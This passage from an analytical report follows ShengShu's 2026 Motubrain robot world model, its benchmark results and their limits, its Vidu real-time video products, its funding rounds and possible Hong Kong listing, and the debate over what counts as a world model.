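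Moonshot is the best evidence that such fears can be overdone. It trained on Alibaba's chips, according to Bloomberg, and still produced a model that beat Alibaba's. Evidently Alibaba either didn't use any influence it had to hold Moonshot back, or tried and failed. But Alibaba had more to lose by harming Moonshot, because it had bought a stake several times larger than any it is likely to have bought in ShengShu.

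In return for these risks, ShengShu gets money, a supplier with a reason to find it chips during a shortage, and a well-known backer that reassures other investors. Selling Vidu through Alibaba Cloud also brings ShengShu business customers it would otherwise have to find one by one, although the same sales staff also offer HappyHorse and Wan. According to 经济参考报, Alibaba Cloud also led ShengShu's next round in July, which is consistent with the first months of Alibaba's staged approach having gone well.

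The longer ShengShu builds on one company's servers, the more it would cost to move. Its engineers tune their software to particular chips and storage systems, and any cloud credits it has can't be used elsewhere. The open weights of Wan and Qwen are less of a problem because Alibaba can't take back what people have already downloaded, though it could keep later versions to itself. ShengShu could reduce its dependence by running part of Vidu on another company's cloud, such as that of Baidu, which also backs ShengShu.

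## April to September 2026: Motubrain and real-time Vidu

On 29 April 2026, 19 days after announcing the Series B, ShengShu introduced Motubrain, the successor to Motus. Most of the work must have been done before Alibaba Cloud's money arrived. Motus had run on Alibaba's video generator Wan, so it was weak evidence that Vidu could be developed into a robot model. According to the technical report *Motubrain*, the new model started from Vidu's pretrained parameters, so ShengShu's two product lines now shared technology. The Motubrain Team did not state which version of Vidu it used, how large the model is or how many hours of data went into it.

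### What changed from Motus

Motubrain keeps the separate noise levels for video and actions, so one network can still switch between the same five tasks. The parts and the way they connect are different:

| | Motus | Motubrain |
|---|---|---|
| Video network | Alibaba's Wan 2.2 5B | Vidu |
| Instructions | Alibaba's Qwen3-VL plus a small transformer | a text stream inside the model |
| Layers where video and action tokens share attention | all | the middle half |
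| Actions in pretraining | codes inferred from optical flow | movements of the robot's hands |
| What unlabelled video trains | the video and action networks | the video network only |

Restricting the shared attention to the middle layers mainly saves computation. In versions without robot pretraining, it also raised the success rate in randomised RoboTwin scenes from 88.8% to 89.5%.

The new format for actions is meant to let one model learn from different robots. Motubrain describes where each hand should go relative to where it is in the current camera frame. With *p* for position and *R* for rotation, and *s* marking the current state, the target for step *i* is:

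(p_i − p_s, R_s⁻¹R_i, gripper opening)

If one robot moves its hand from 40 to 45 centimetres in front of its body and a longer-armed robot moves its hand from 60 to 65, their joints turn through different angles, but in this format both recordings contain the same 5-centimetre movement. The format uses ten numbers for each hand: three for position, six for rotation and one for the gripper. The pretraining recordings came only from two-armed robots, so the format has not been shown to work for robots of every shape.

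The team first trained only the video network, using first-person video and robot recordings. It then froze that network and trained the action network on data from robots whose commands were known. A final stage adapted the model to one particular robot. This training does not use Motus's latent actions, which were meant to teach arm movements from unlabelled video. Ordinary video now helps Motubrain predict what a scene will look like, while the action network has to learn its commands from robot data.

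### A simulator with little room left

On the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator, Motubrain had success rates of 95.8% in clean scenes and 96.1% in randomised ones, about 7 and 9 points higher than Motus. ShengShu's launch release gave the average as 96.0%, while later reports quoted the clean-scene score.

Later models came close to Motubrain's score but did not pass it. *Riemann-1.0* (2026) reported an average of 94.3% in August, and *Rolling-WAM* (2026) reported 93.5% and 93.0% for the two settings in September. So few failures remain that results on individual tasks are more informative than the average. In randomised scenes, Motubrain failed about 196 of 5,000 trials, 57 of them while trying to hang up a mug. A rival model could gain a full percentage point by improving on that task alone.

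A robot can also score highly on some tasks without a model of the future. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) describes a simple controller, trained on the same 27,500 demonstrations, that combines an existing image-recognition network with a small network that outputs actions. In randomised scenes, it opened a laptop in 95% of trials and scanned an object in 77%. Those rates were below Motubrain's 99% and 90% but above the 91% and 66% that Motus had achieved.

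A larger problem is that Motubrain, like Motus, was trained on randomised scenes before it was tested on them. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (*Fast-WAM*, 2026) reported 91.8% for their own robot model under those conditions. When Guo, Jing and colleagues (*PINT*, 2026) trained Fast-WAM on clean scenes only, it succeeded in 1.8% of trials in RoboTwin's hard setting, while their own model, PINT, reached 15.5%. The drop can also vary greatly by task. *SWAM* (2026) lists a model that, between easy and hard scenes, falls from 86% to 4% at opening a microwave but only from 100% to 98% at shaking a bottle. The Motubrain Team gave no result for training on clean scenes alone, which would have been much better evidence for a general model than another point near the maximum score.

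### What 63.77 on WorldArena measures

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model predicts video of robots at work. It rescales 16 measurements of the generated video to a range of 0 to 100 and averages them to get the EWMScore. The measurements cover picture quality, motion, consistency, physical plausibility, depth and response to instructions. Motubrain scored 63.77, the highest on the leaderboard that its developers published.

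Its lead comes from the motion category. One of the three metrics there measures smoothness, but the other two reward the amount of movement, whether or not the movement is right. Removing all three changes the order:

| Model | EWMScore | Average without the three motion metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Motubrain | 63.77 | 64.2 |
| FlowWAM-FiveAges | 63.71 | 69.0 |
| ABot-PhysWorld | 62.63 | 65.9 |
| GigaWorld-1 | 62.34 | 67.7 |
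| Wan 2.6 | 59.80 | 63.0 |

The comparison with Wan 2.6 isn't quite fair either, because Wan works from a written instruction while Motubrain also received the robot's recorded actions. On the metric that compares the arm's path with the real one, Motubrain scored 0.48 and Wan 0.12. Some of that gap arises because the recorded actions indicate where the arm will go. GigaWorld-1 scored higher than both, at 0.54.

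None of the 16 metrics tests where the cup ends up when the first frame stays the same and the push changes. The closest is "action following", which measures how much the clips differ when a model gets three different instructions for the same opening frame. Motubrain scored 0.02 out of 1. That score is hard to interpret because Motubrain takes its direction from recorded arm movements, and even a high score would show only that the clips differ, not that they are accurate.

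*CtrlWAM* (2026) reports that real recordings score 66.92 out of 100 on a 15-metric version of the test. This isn't a strict upper limit, because the recordings have a lower resolution than the generated clips. *GreenWAM* (2026), also using a 15-metric version, reports 63.31 for its own model and at most 63.16 for Motubrain. By October, Motubrain had a close successor at the top of the index, and the best models scored only a few points below real recordings.

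Shang and colleagues found that EWMScore correlated strongly with people's ratings of the videos (0.825, where 1 is perfect) but weakly with success at planning a robot's actions (0.36). The planning figure is uncertain because it comes from only six models. The Motubrain Team acknowledged this gap and argued that its model bridges it by doing well on both WorldArena and RoboTwin. But the team trained the model separately for each test, and success at both doesn't show that better video prediction caused the better control. WorldArena lists a Jun Zhu at Tsinghua as an author. ShengShu's founder, who advised on Motubrain, has the same name and university. The leaderboard is public and most of its metrics are automatic, but an independent test would be stronger evidence.

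### Real robots and the named partners

The real-robot trials were longer and more varied than those for Motus. The team trained Motubrain on 100 demonstrations per task. It scored performance out of 100, with equal weight for each step. A step earned full credit if the robot completed it on the first attempt, 80% after one retry, 50% after two, and nothing after three or more.

| Task | Steps | Trials | Average time | Score |
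|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring a drink while scooping food into a bowl | 7 | 5 | 33 seconds | 98.54 |
| Mixing and serving a cocktail | 15 | 7 | 124 seconds | 97.34 |
| Arranging and watering flowers | 10 | 10 | 138 seconds | 83.30 |

These are impressive sequences for a model that received its instruction once and had no separate planner. The flower task was the hardest, and the robot got worse as the vase filled. It scored 5.6 out of 10 for picking up the third stem, compared with 8.8 for the first. The team didn't report how many trials succeeded from start to finish, and it didn't test any other model on these tasks with the same scoring. It claimed a "significantly higher success rate" than vision-language-action models but gave no figures.

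To test Motubrain in new surroundings, the team trained it on one scene with one kind of flower and vase, then tried four unseen combinations. The success rate was above 80%, but the team didn't report the number of trials. The evidence on different robot bodies is weaker. Motubrain needed 50 to 100 demonstrations to adapt to a new machine, and the team showed it working on several humanoids but didn't publish scores for each robot.

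In an independent test, Guo and colleagues ran the earlier model, Motus, on five real-world tasks for two-armed robots. It succeeded in 35% of trials under familiar conditions and 9% under unfamiliar ones. Pi-0.5, which Motus had beaten in trials by Motus's developers, reached 67% and 35%. Motubrain may well do better, but nobody has published the same comparison for it.

In April ShengShu mentioned robotics firms without naming them. It has since named SimpleAI, Anyverse Dynamics and Astribot, a Shenzhen maker of humanoid robots, as deployment partners. These partnerships have been announced, but the technical report documents only trials by ShengShu's own team, on robots whose makers it doesn't identify. It doesn't give the number of robots in use at customers' sites, the hours they have worked or how often people had to intervene, figures that would distinguish a deployment from a trial.

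Simulator scores may also be a poor guide to how well a model works once deployed. In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models in simulation and on a physical robot and found only a weak link between the two sets of results. Several models scored close to zero on the real robot, although each condition had only 10 to 20 trials. Adding touch sensors to Fast-WAM raised its average success on two physical tasks from 17.5% to 37.5%. ShengShu's general world model is supposed to handle touch. Motubrain does not yet, and its developers list it as future work.

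### From five seconds to a tenth of a second

Without special measures, Motubrain took 4.9 seconds to produce one plan. The Motubrain Team cut this to 0.09 seconds, or about 11 plans a second:

| Change, added to those above it | Time per plan |
|---|---|
| None (50 noise-removal steps) | 4.90 seconds |
| 30 steps instead of 50 | 2.90 seconds |
| Software compiled for the chip | 0.98 seconds |
| Numbers stored with 8 bits | 0.88 seconds |
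| Reuse of earlier estimates | 0.20 seconds |
| Video frozen early, only actions updated | 0.09 seconds |

Motubrain can reuse velocity estimates because the path from noise to data is nearly straight. It compares the direction of two successive estimates, and if they are similar enough, it skips the next few runs of the network and uses the latest estimate instead.

The last change matters more for the idea of a world model. In the version adapted to a robot, action tokens can attend to video tokens, but not the reverse. The model can therefore remove noise from the video and actions together for a few steps, then finish only the actions, so the robot moves without a finished prediction of the video. Because the predicted video no longer depends on the chosen actions, this version can't compare the results of two possible pushes before making one. The version on WorldArena, which does predict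 from actions, must have used different attention rules.

The team says the speed-up changed average success by less than a percentage point. But the top speed and the top scores come from different versions of the model. The team measured the 0.09 seconds on a version that plans a whole stretch at once, which scored 91.9% and 92.3% on RoboTwin. The version that scored 95.8% and 96.1% works in successive chunks and takes in a new camera frame before each. The model also runs on cloud chips rather than on the robot, which would benefit Alibaba Cloud if such robots ever sold in large numbers.

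### Whether a robot needs to generate the future while it acts

Yuan and colleagues had asked this question directly in March. Learning to predict video might improve a robot model either by teaching the network how objects move or by giving the robot a preview to act on. They built versions of Fast-WAM that separate these two effects. All the versions began with Wan 2.2 and a new action network of about 1 billion parameters.

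In the main version, the network learns to predict both video and actions, but its action tokens can never read the future frames. On the robot it processes the current camera image once and goes straight to the actions. Two other versions generate the future video as well, either together with the actions or before them. A fourth is the same as the main version but skips the video prediction in training. These are the average success rates in the RoboTwin and LIBERO simulations:

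| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on video, generates none while acting | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Generates video and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Generates video, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video prediction in training | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Generating future video first made almost no difference, but leaving video out of training lowered the RoboTwin score by 8 points. On a real towel-folding task, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. The main version needed 190 milliseconds per plan, compared with 810 for the one that generates video first. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may be valuable mainly for training.

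The 8 points measure the benefit of continuing to predict video while learning the robot tasks. Because the fourth version also started from Wan, they don't show how much Wan's learning from the web helped. The experiment by Yu and colleagues, who replaced Wan's parameters with random ones, is better evidence about the effect of web video.

In November, *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) showed that the first result may hold only in familiar conditions. The researchers compared a Fast-WAM-style model with one that generates the future first. Both used the same Wan network and the same size of action network, and both were trained on 95,000 real robot recordings from 564 scenes. The researchers then tested them on tasks in surroundings that neither had seen. In simulation, the Fast-WAM-style model succeeded in 9.2% of trials and the other in 96.7%. On a real robot, the rates were 13.3%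 and 80.0%. The Fast-WAM robot sometimes handled the wrong object or gave up after a missed grasp, even though the video network could predict plausible futures in the same rooms.

The size of that gap is somewhat uncertain because Kapoor and colleagues trained the losing model themselves, it failed every trial on two of the three simulated tasks, and there were only 20 trials per task at each setting. In their tests on an altered version of LIBERO, the gap was in the same direction but much smaller, at 44.5% versus 51.6%.

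They also found a cheaper way to keep most of the benefit. Because an ordinary network's first estimate is a blur of all possible futures, they trained the network to estimate the average velocity over the whole path instead:

clean future ≈ noise − average velocity

One run of the network then indicates a specific future, and the action network reads the intermediate values of that run without waiting for any frames. In training, the researchers ran the process backwards on each recording to find the noise that leads to the recorded future, so that the preview matched the recorded actions. The resulting model, iWAM, succeeded in 93.3% of simulated trials. A faster variant reached 85.0% on the real robot.

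PINT suggests that generating future video isn't the only remedy. Without it, PINT succeeded in 79.5% of trials on another altered version of LIBERO, compared with 51.5% for Fast-WAM. Adding future video raised PINT's score only to 81.0% and more than doubled the time per plan. PINT's gain came mostly from how it combined the video network with a language model.

If the benefit comes from learning to predict video during training, as Fast-WAM suggests, ShengShu's video experience is useful for robots, but the visual polish that Vidu's customers pay for contributes little, since the robot may never produce a finished frame. There is also no sign yet that Vidu is a better starting point than Wan, which is free. Without its robot pretraining, Motubrain scored 91.5% and 91.3% on RoboTwin, almost exactly what Fast-WAM achieved from Wan with no robot pretraining. However, the designs differ, and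 the Motubrain Team did not train the same model once from Vidu and once from Wan, which would settle the question.

The iWAM result supports the case for a general world model, because a preview seems to matter most in places the robot doesn't know. It also exposes a weakness in Motubrain's speed claim. The team tested its frozen-video shortcut on RoboTwin and on its own real tasks, for which it had training data, but if Kapoor and colleagues are right, a loss in performance would be more likely to appear in unfamiliar places.

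### Moving while the next plan is on its way

A robot that stops to wait for each plan moves in jerks and can't follow a moving object. To avoid stopping, it can request the next plan while carrying out the current one, which engineers call asynchronous execution. But by the time the new plan arrives, its first actions are out of date. If the delay is 0.8 seconds and the robot takes 10 actions a second, it has already carried out eight actions from the old plan, so the first eight in the new plan are too late to use. The two plans may also differ, in which case a sudden switch makes the arm jump.

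In August, the Motubrain Team compared six ways of handling this in *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026). Each plan contained 24 actions, and the median delay from camera to movement was those same 0.8 seconds. That is almost nine times the 0.09 seconds quoted for the model in April, because it includes the camera, the network connection and the robot's own controls. The team ran three tasks, with five trials for each method, and scored completed steps out of 100:

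| Method | Objects on a conveyor | Block into a slot | Food into a microwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for each plan | 20 | 72.5 | 96 |
| Switch to the new plan at once | 20 | 40 | 44 |
| Average the two finished plans | 40 | 37.5 | 80 |
| Blend them during noise removal | 80 | 27.5 | 80 |
| Train the network to continue the old plan | 96 | 70 | 96 |

The sixth method, which steers the velocity towards the old plan, scored only 30 on the conveyor.

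Blending worked well when the motion only had to be smooth, but badly when the block had to fit into a slot, because the average of two good routes to the slot can miss it. The best method trains the network to continue from the actions already committed, which it receives as input. On the block task, this method nearly matched waiting and finished in 12 seconds instead of 19. With five trials, the difference between 70 and 72.5 is not meaningful, but blending's drop to 27.5 is probably real. That result counts against the April design, which blended old and new actions in much the same way.

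Other groups met the same problem. In *SAVE-WAM* (2026), a rival model hit a block with a hammer in 96% of randomised trials when it waited for each plan, but in only 76% to 80% with two fixed asynchronous schedules. A method that checks the old plan against new camera images raised success to 100%. Continuing an old plan can still be wrong, for example when somebody puts an obstacle in the way and the committed actions lead towards it. The Motubrain Team left that case unsolved.

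### Vidu S1 and S2

ShengShu was also trying to make Vidu respond in real time. In July, Vidu S1 offered live characters that users could interact with, at 540p. Vidu S2 followed in September at 720p. The S series also lets users edit a video while it is running, whereas earlier versions of Vidu took a prompt and returned a finished clip.

A faster version of the ordinary model would not be enough for this. ShengShu's TurboDiffusion software could already make a clip in less time than it takes to play. But the ordinary method removes noise from all the frames together, and early frames draw on later ones through attention. No frame is ready to show until the whole clip is finished, so a user who speaks while it plays can't affect the rest of it.

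A live generator has to work forwards in short chunks, each of which can draw only on earlier frames and the user's latest input. Motubrain's chunk-by-chunk version follows the same rule. The program keeps the results of earlier computation to avoid reprocessing the whole past, and it has to discard or compress the oldest material as the session goes on.

Each chunk must also be generated in the time it takes to play. Twelve frames at 24 frames a second last half a second, so a network that needs 50 steps would have 10 milliseconds for each, and one that needs four would have 125. Developers usually reduce the number of steps by training a fast network to imitate a slower one, which loses some detail and variety. Higher resolution also requires more computation, since a 720p frame has 1.8 times as many pixels as a 540p frame, and full attention within it takes about 3.2 times as many comparisons.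 This explains why live output began well below the 1080p that Vidu could produce in 2024.

Working forwards makes errors harder to correct. If a character's sleeve changes colour slightly in one chunk, the next chunk starts from the new colour, and small changes can build up into a different sleeve. GreenWAM makes its 20-second robot predictions this way, starting each block of about seven seconds from four frames it generated itself. A robot gets a fresh camera image to correct the errors. A model generating a live character has no such reference, so it needs either training on its own imperfect output or a fixed picture to refer back to.

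The speed and forward order are also useful to a robot, and they are the clearest technical link between Vidu and Motubrain. But the inputs differ: Vidu's users speak or make edits to describe what they want to see, while a robot's command has a physical result that the model can predict incorrectly. Researchers disagree about whether interactive video like Vidu's counts as a world model.

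## July to December 2026: a larger round and a possible Hong Kong listing

On 6 July 2026, less than three months after the Series B, ShengShu announced that it had raised another $500 million. Liu called it the largest single round yet for a general-world-model company in China. That depends on which companies count as general-world-model companies, because Kling, which also sells generated video, raised more than five times as much in the same month.

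### What is known about the July round

刘 converts the sum to about 3.4 billion yuan and 钟 to about 3.37 billion because they use different exchange rates. Both call it a B+ round, while some other reports call it a Series C.

Who led the July round matters more, and the reports conflict. 经济参考报 wrote in August that Alibaba Cloud led it, joined by a national fund, several industrial investors and venture capital firms. Later in the article, it credits Alibaba with leading ShengShu's "B round", which was the April round. 刘 names no July investors and mentions Alibaba Cloud only for April. 钟 names a lead investor for February and April but not for July.

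经济参考报 may have confused July's investors with April's, since the April group also consisted of a state fund, industrial companies and venture capital firms. Or its reporter may have learned the July investors' names in the month after the announcement. Until ShengShu or Alibaba confirms who led the July round, it is poor evidence that Alibaba was pleased with its first investment.

Whether Alibaba joined the July round also makes a large difference to its stake. Assuming that Alibaba Cloud supplied half the April money and owned about 7% of ShengShu afterwards, and that July's investors paid the April price, the company would be worth roughly $2.5 billion with the new cash included. On those assumptions, Alibaba's stake fell to just under 6% if it did not invest in July, or rose to about 16% if it supplied half of that round as well. Nobody has reported the July valuation, and a higher price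 would make both changes smaller.

Liu gives no budget for the money, but reports Zhu's view that varied data built around video is the most workable route to a general world model, and that the field is entering a phase in which scale drives progress. The experiments described earlier partly support Zhu, since web video and robot recordings both improved robot models. They don't show how long the gains would continue as the data and the network grow, which is the part of Zhu's argument that would justify a round this large.

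### Adding up the year

ShengShu announced its February and April rounds in yuan and its July round in dollars, so the total depends slightly on the exchange rate. The first yuan column uses the rate in Mo and Kim's April report, 6.8355 yuan to the dollar, and the second uses 钟's August rate of about 6.74. The dollar column uses the April rate.

| Round | Sum as reported | Yuan at 6.8355 | Yuan at 6.74 | Dollars |
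|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, A+ | over 600 million yuan | 0.60 billion | 0.60 billion | $88 million |
| April, B | about 2 billion yuan | 2.00 billion | 2.00 billion | $293 million |
| July, B+ | $500 million | 3.42 billion | 3.37 billion | $500 million |
| Total | | 6.02 billion | 5.97 billion | about $880 million |

钟 puts the total at nearly 6 billion yuan, which matches. The exact total is still uncertain because February's sum was "over" 600 million yuan and April's was, by some accounts, "nearly" 2 billion.

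At the assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, $880 million would rent 20,000 chips for about 20 months. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba was supplying roughly that many chips to Moonshot, so ShengShu could now afford computing on the scale of a leading Chinese chatbot company, but only for that long and only if it spent none of the money on staff or robots.

### The other companies raising money for world models

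亿邦动力网's *从视频到世界模型 生数科技在造具身智能的通用大脑* (2026), a September profile of ShengShu, reported that many people were calling 2026 the first year of world models and that investors were putting billions into the field, although the industry had no common standard for the term. The companies that raised this money make very different products.

HiDream makes images and video. According to 智东西's *21亿元押注世界模型，国家队、金融资本、产业资本同时出手* (2026), it will spend its latest round on a "native omni-modal world model", a name it already uses for its HiDream-O1 series. These models handle text, images and video as tokens in a single transformer. They omit the autoencoder that Vidu uses to compress video, because compression loses fine detail. The main public results that 智东西 cites are two rankings for still images, in which one version came first among open models worldwide in May and another came first in China in June.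 These rankings don't measure whether a model can predict how a cup moves when pushed. HiDream is also working with a robotics company on generating training data, which is more relevant to world models but at an early stage.

VAST generates 3D objects for games, animation and 3D printing. *影眸发布世界生成模型、VAST完成30亿元融资* (赵, 2026) describes VAST's field as moving from making objects to making whole worlds. A rival product, Hyper3D WorldGen, turns one picture of a scene into separate 3D objects and works out which ones rest on or hang from others. It can therefore record that a cup is standing on a table, but a developer would still need a physics simulator or a model trained to predict motion to find out where the cup would go if pushed. One of WorldGen's creators told reporters that, strictly speaking, they had not made it for robots.

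Manifold AI is closer to ShengShu's robot work. Caixin's *Chinese Startup Manifold AI Raises Fresh Funding* (2026) reported in June that the Beijing company, which was testing a world action model, had raised several hundred million yuan from investors including a state-backed fund and an investment arm of the carmaker BAIC. GigaAI, whose GigaWorld-1 model ranked below Motubrain on WorldArena, raised 3.5 billion yuan in three months.

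Outside China, World Labs (2026) raised $1 billion in February for models that build lasting 3D worlds from text, images or video, and robotics is one of several intended uses. The video company Runway raised $315 million that month, according to Bloomberg's *AI Video Startup Runway Valued at $5.3 Billion With New Funding* (2026). In November, the Paris-based robotics company Genesis AI raised $500 million, the same amount ShengShu had raised in July, according to 中金在线's *英伟达、AMD、三星都来了！机器人独角兽Genesis融资5亿美元* (2026).

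| Company | Main product | Money raised in 2026 | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | 3D worlds | $1 billion in one round | not given |
| ShengShu | video, robot models | about $880 million in three rounds | over $2 billion after April, unconfirmed |
| VAST | 3D objects | about 5 billion yuan ($730 million) in under half a year | not given |
| Genesis AI | robots | $500 million in one round | $3.5 billion |
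| Runway | video | $315 million in one round | $5.3 billion |
| HiDream | images and video | over 2.1 billion yuan ($310 million) in about three months | over $1 billion |

ShengShu raised nearly three times as much as Runway did in its February round, although its only reported valuation was less than half of Runway's. Chinese and American investors may price such companies differently, and Runway may have far more revenue. Genesis AI, a useful comparison for the robot plan, was less than two years old and in its Series A when investors agreed to a higher valuation than the one reported for ShengShu in April. Some investors evidently valued general-purpose robotics alone in the billions, so ShengShu's investors may have assigned substantial value to Motubrain too. But the Genesis round came four months after ShengShu's, and neither company's investors have explained how they reached their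 valuation.

### The plan to list in Hong Kong

On 18 August 智通财经's *新股消息* (2026) relayed a report that ShengShu was considering a Hong Kong initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The offering could raise more than $500 million, possibly in 2027. ShengShu was reportedly working with two Chinese investment banks, CICC and CITIC Securities. The company and both banks declined to comment.

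钟 and 中财网's *阿里巴巴支持AI视频平台生数科技拟香港IPO* (2026) reported the same banks, sum and timing within two days. All three accounts cite unnamed people and probably come from one original report, so they don't confirm one another. 钟 adds that talks were continuing and that the size and date could change.

ShengShu's change to a joint-stock company in March fits the plan to list in Hong Kong. The market also suited a listing, as IPOs there had already raised about $40 billion in 2026, according to 中财网. Among ShengShu's competitors, PixVerse was reportedly aiming to list there as early as 2026, and in October Kling had picked banks for an offering of at least $1 billion, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI reportedly picks banks for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Investors may therefore be able to choose among three Chinese video-generation companies, and ShengShu could be the last of them to list.

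CITIC Securities, reportedly one of ShengShu's banks, also co-led the July round of Kling, a competitor, and expects few video companies to last. Large banks keep such roles separate, but CITIC, while owning part of Kling, would have to persuade investors that ShengShu will be one of the survivors.

By early December there appeared to be no public prospectus, denial or change of plan. This is weak evidence either way, because Hong Kong has let specialist technology companies file confidentially since 2025.

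A prospectus would include ShengShu's audited revenue and losses and list its main shareholders and largest suppliers. It would therefore probably show the size of Alibaba's stake and how much ShengShu pays for cloud services. None of these figures is public, and neither is the base figure for the tenfold growth that ShengShu claims for 2025.

Separate revenue figures for Vidu and Motubrain would be the most useful disclosure. If ShengShu were worth $2.5 billion and Vidu had annual recurring revenue of $40 million, Vidu would be worth about $1.4 billion at Kling's multiple of 36, leaving $1.1 billion for the robots and the general world model. If Vidu's recurring revenue were $70 million, video alone would account for the whole valuation.

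An IPO would also normally convert preferred shares into ordinary ones, so the early investors would give up their right to be paid first. Any gap between the headline valuation and the value of an ordinary share, like the one Gornall and Strebulaev measured, would then have to close.

### Whether the video business supports the price

The best argument for these valuations is that customers now pay large amounts for generated video. The clearest case is short dramas, which are serials made for phones in episodes of a minute or two. Cai Yiming, the technology chief of a production company, told 经济参考报 that using AI had cut the cost of making one from 300,000–500,000 yuan to 30,000–50,000 yuan. At a tenth of the price, producers can make many more of them and see which attract an audience.

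Viewers also pay for AI short dramas. Fang Han, chairman of the Chinese technology company Kunlun, said annual recurring revenue at its AI short-drama platforms had passed $700 million by the end of June. Kling's users rose from 60 million at the end of 2025 to more than 100 million in early June. A single short advertisement featuring the virtual lead actress of one popular AI drama could reportedly bring in several hundred thousand yuan. Vidu is used in advertising, animation and film, according to 中财网. Zheng Xuanle, who runs the investment firm Lighthouse Capital, said investors had moved from pricing a concept to pricing actual business, though his firm works with start-ups in the field and benefits when their valuations rise.

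Most of that money doesn't go to the company that makes the video model. If a drama costs 40,000 yuan and a fifth of that, 8,000 yuan, pays for generating video, ShengShu would have to generate video for about 59,000 dramas a year to earn that $70 million (about 475 million yuan) from short dramas alone. Cheaper production helps ShengShu only if the number of dramas grows faster than the price of generating each one falls.

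经济参考报 lists expensive computing, consumers who don't stay, and copyright as industry-wide problems. Computing costs are a particular problem for ShengShu's newer products. Supplying ordinary software to one more customer costs almost nothing, but a video generator has to run a large network for every clip. Vidu S1, the live version from July, lets a user talk to a character by video call for as long as they like, at 25 frames a second. If each conversation occupied one chip at $3 an hour, a user who talked for an hour a day would cost ShengShu about $90 a month. Faster software could let several users share a chip, and ShengShu has been good at speeding up its models, but its costs would still rise with the time users spend talking.

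Weak retention makes user counts a poor guide to future revenue. HiDream reports more than 50 million users, but its paying users number in the millions at most. Studios and advertisers should be steadier customers. 智东西 argues that once a film or advertising company has rebuilt its work around AI, it will find changing supplier expensive. But competing generators accept much the same prompts and reference pictures, so a studio could switch models without changing how it works. It might switch to ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, which can make 30 seconds of video at a time, almost twice as much as Vidu Q3.

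智东西 counts copyright among the industry's strengths because newcomers can't easily obtain the rights to images, characters and people's likenesses that good footage involves. This protects a company only if it has those rights, and ShengShu has not disclosed where Vidu's training video came from. Vidu's most heavily promoted feature adds a further risk because users can upload a picture of somebody else's cartoon character and ask for a new scene. If a court held ShengShu partly responsible for such clips, it could force the company to block them or pay for them. ShengShu would then have to choose without knowing how many of its customers came to make such clips.

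## July to September 2026: the dispute over what counts as a world model

ShengShu's investors paid for a "general world model" at a time when companies were using "world model" for video generators, 3D scene builders and robot controllers alike. The British psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people reason by running small-scale models of reality in their heads. *Research on World Models Is Not Merely Injecting* (2026) credits David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with introducing the concept in 2018, but researchers had applied it to neural networks by the early 1990s, according to World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, "World Models", popularised it. They trained one network to compress each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, and a second to predict the next list from the current one and the player's action. A very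 small third network chose the actions. In one experiment, the third network practised only inside the second network's predictions, which Ha and Schmidhuber called a dream, and then played the real game successfully. In some dreams it also found movements that stopped the game's monsters from firing, which worked only because the predictions were wrong, and a robot that plans with a faulty world model runs the same risk of relying on actions that fail in reality.

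### ShengShu's definition and its five levels

*General World Models from First-Principles*, a 2026 manuscript by Zhu, Tan and colleagues, sets out ShengShu's position that a general world model must understand the world as it is, imagine what could happen next, and act. *Motus2* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a later robot model from the same group, specifies that the imagined futures must include those that depend on the model's own actions, and that feedback from the outside world must guide what it does. Given a cup near the edge of a table, for example, the model would have to recognise where the cup is, predict the results of several possible pushes, make one, and take account of where the cup ended up.

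Zhu told the World Robot Conference in August that a world model has to connect a generator, a simulator and a robot controller in a loop. Zhu said none of the three qualifies alone, and neither do all three joined in a line. According to 亿邦动力网, Zhu compared the loop to learning to ride a bicycle, where each fall corrects the rider's sense of how the bicycle tips.

Runway had already used the name in December 2023, when it announced a research effort on "general world models". *Introducing General World Models* (Germanidis, 2023) defined a world model as AI that builds an internal model of its surroundings and uses it to simulate what may happen there. ShengShu's definition is more demanding because it also requires the system to act.

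ShengShu also divides progress into five levels, which *世界模型：AI通向物理现实的钥匙* (操, 2026) lists. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations, not ShengShu's own, and the last two are guesses from the names:

| Level | ShengShu's name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | World generation | makes a believable clip of a hand pushing a cup |
| 2 | Interacting with the world | changes the clip as it plays when the user asks for a harder push |
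| 3 | Acting in the world | moves a robot arm to push a real cup |
| 4 | Autonomous world agent | notices that the table needs clearing and clears it |
| 5 | World organiser | coordinates the work of a whole restaurant |

ShengShu matches its current work to the first three levels, presumably with Vidu at level 1, the live Vidu S series at level 2 and Motubrain at level 3. Zhu calls level 1 the base of the whole system and expects the later levels to come more smoothly once level 1 works.

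ShengShu's scale puts video generation at the bottom, which assumes that robots should start from it. ShengShu still needs to prove this, and someone who doubts it would not put video generation there. Some researchers have built models that control robots without generating a picture. On ShengShu's scale, such a model would reach level 3 without passing level 1.

In September, Mao Jiming of GigaAI presented another five-level plan for general world models, according to Gasgoo's *GIGAAI's Mao Jiming* (2026). Mao divides the field into world generation and world action, almost the same terms that ShengShu uses, but he defines world generation as predicting how the world changes after specific actions. Vidu makes clips from prompts and pictures, so it could meet ShengShu's first level without counting as world generation under GigaAI's definition.

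### How ShengShu's own products fit

In a July speech, ShengShu's chief executive, Luo, argued that interactive video, 3D reconstruction and vision-language-action models each fall short of a general world model. His argument is reasonable under ShengShu's definition. Interactive video responds to a user but doesn't move anything in the real world. A 3D reconstruction records where a cup is, but not what would happen if it were pushed. A vision-language-action model can push the cup without predicting the result.

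The criticism also applies to much of what ShengShu sells. Vidu S1, released the same month, is interactive video. In its fastest mode, Motubrain finishes its actions without completing its prediction of the future, which brings it closer to the third kind of model on Luo's list.

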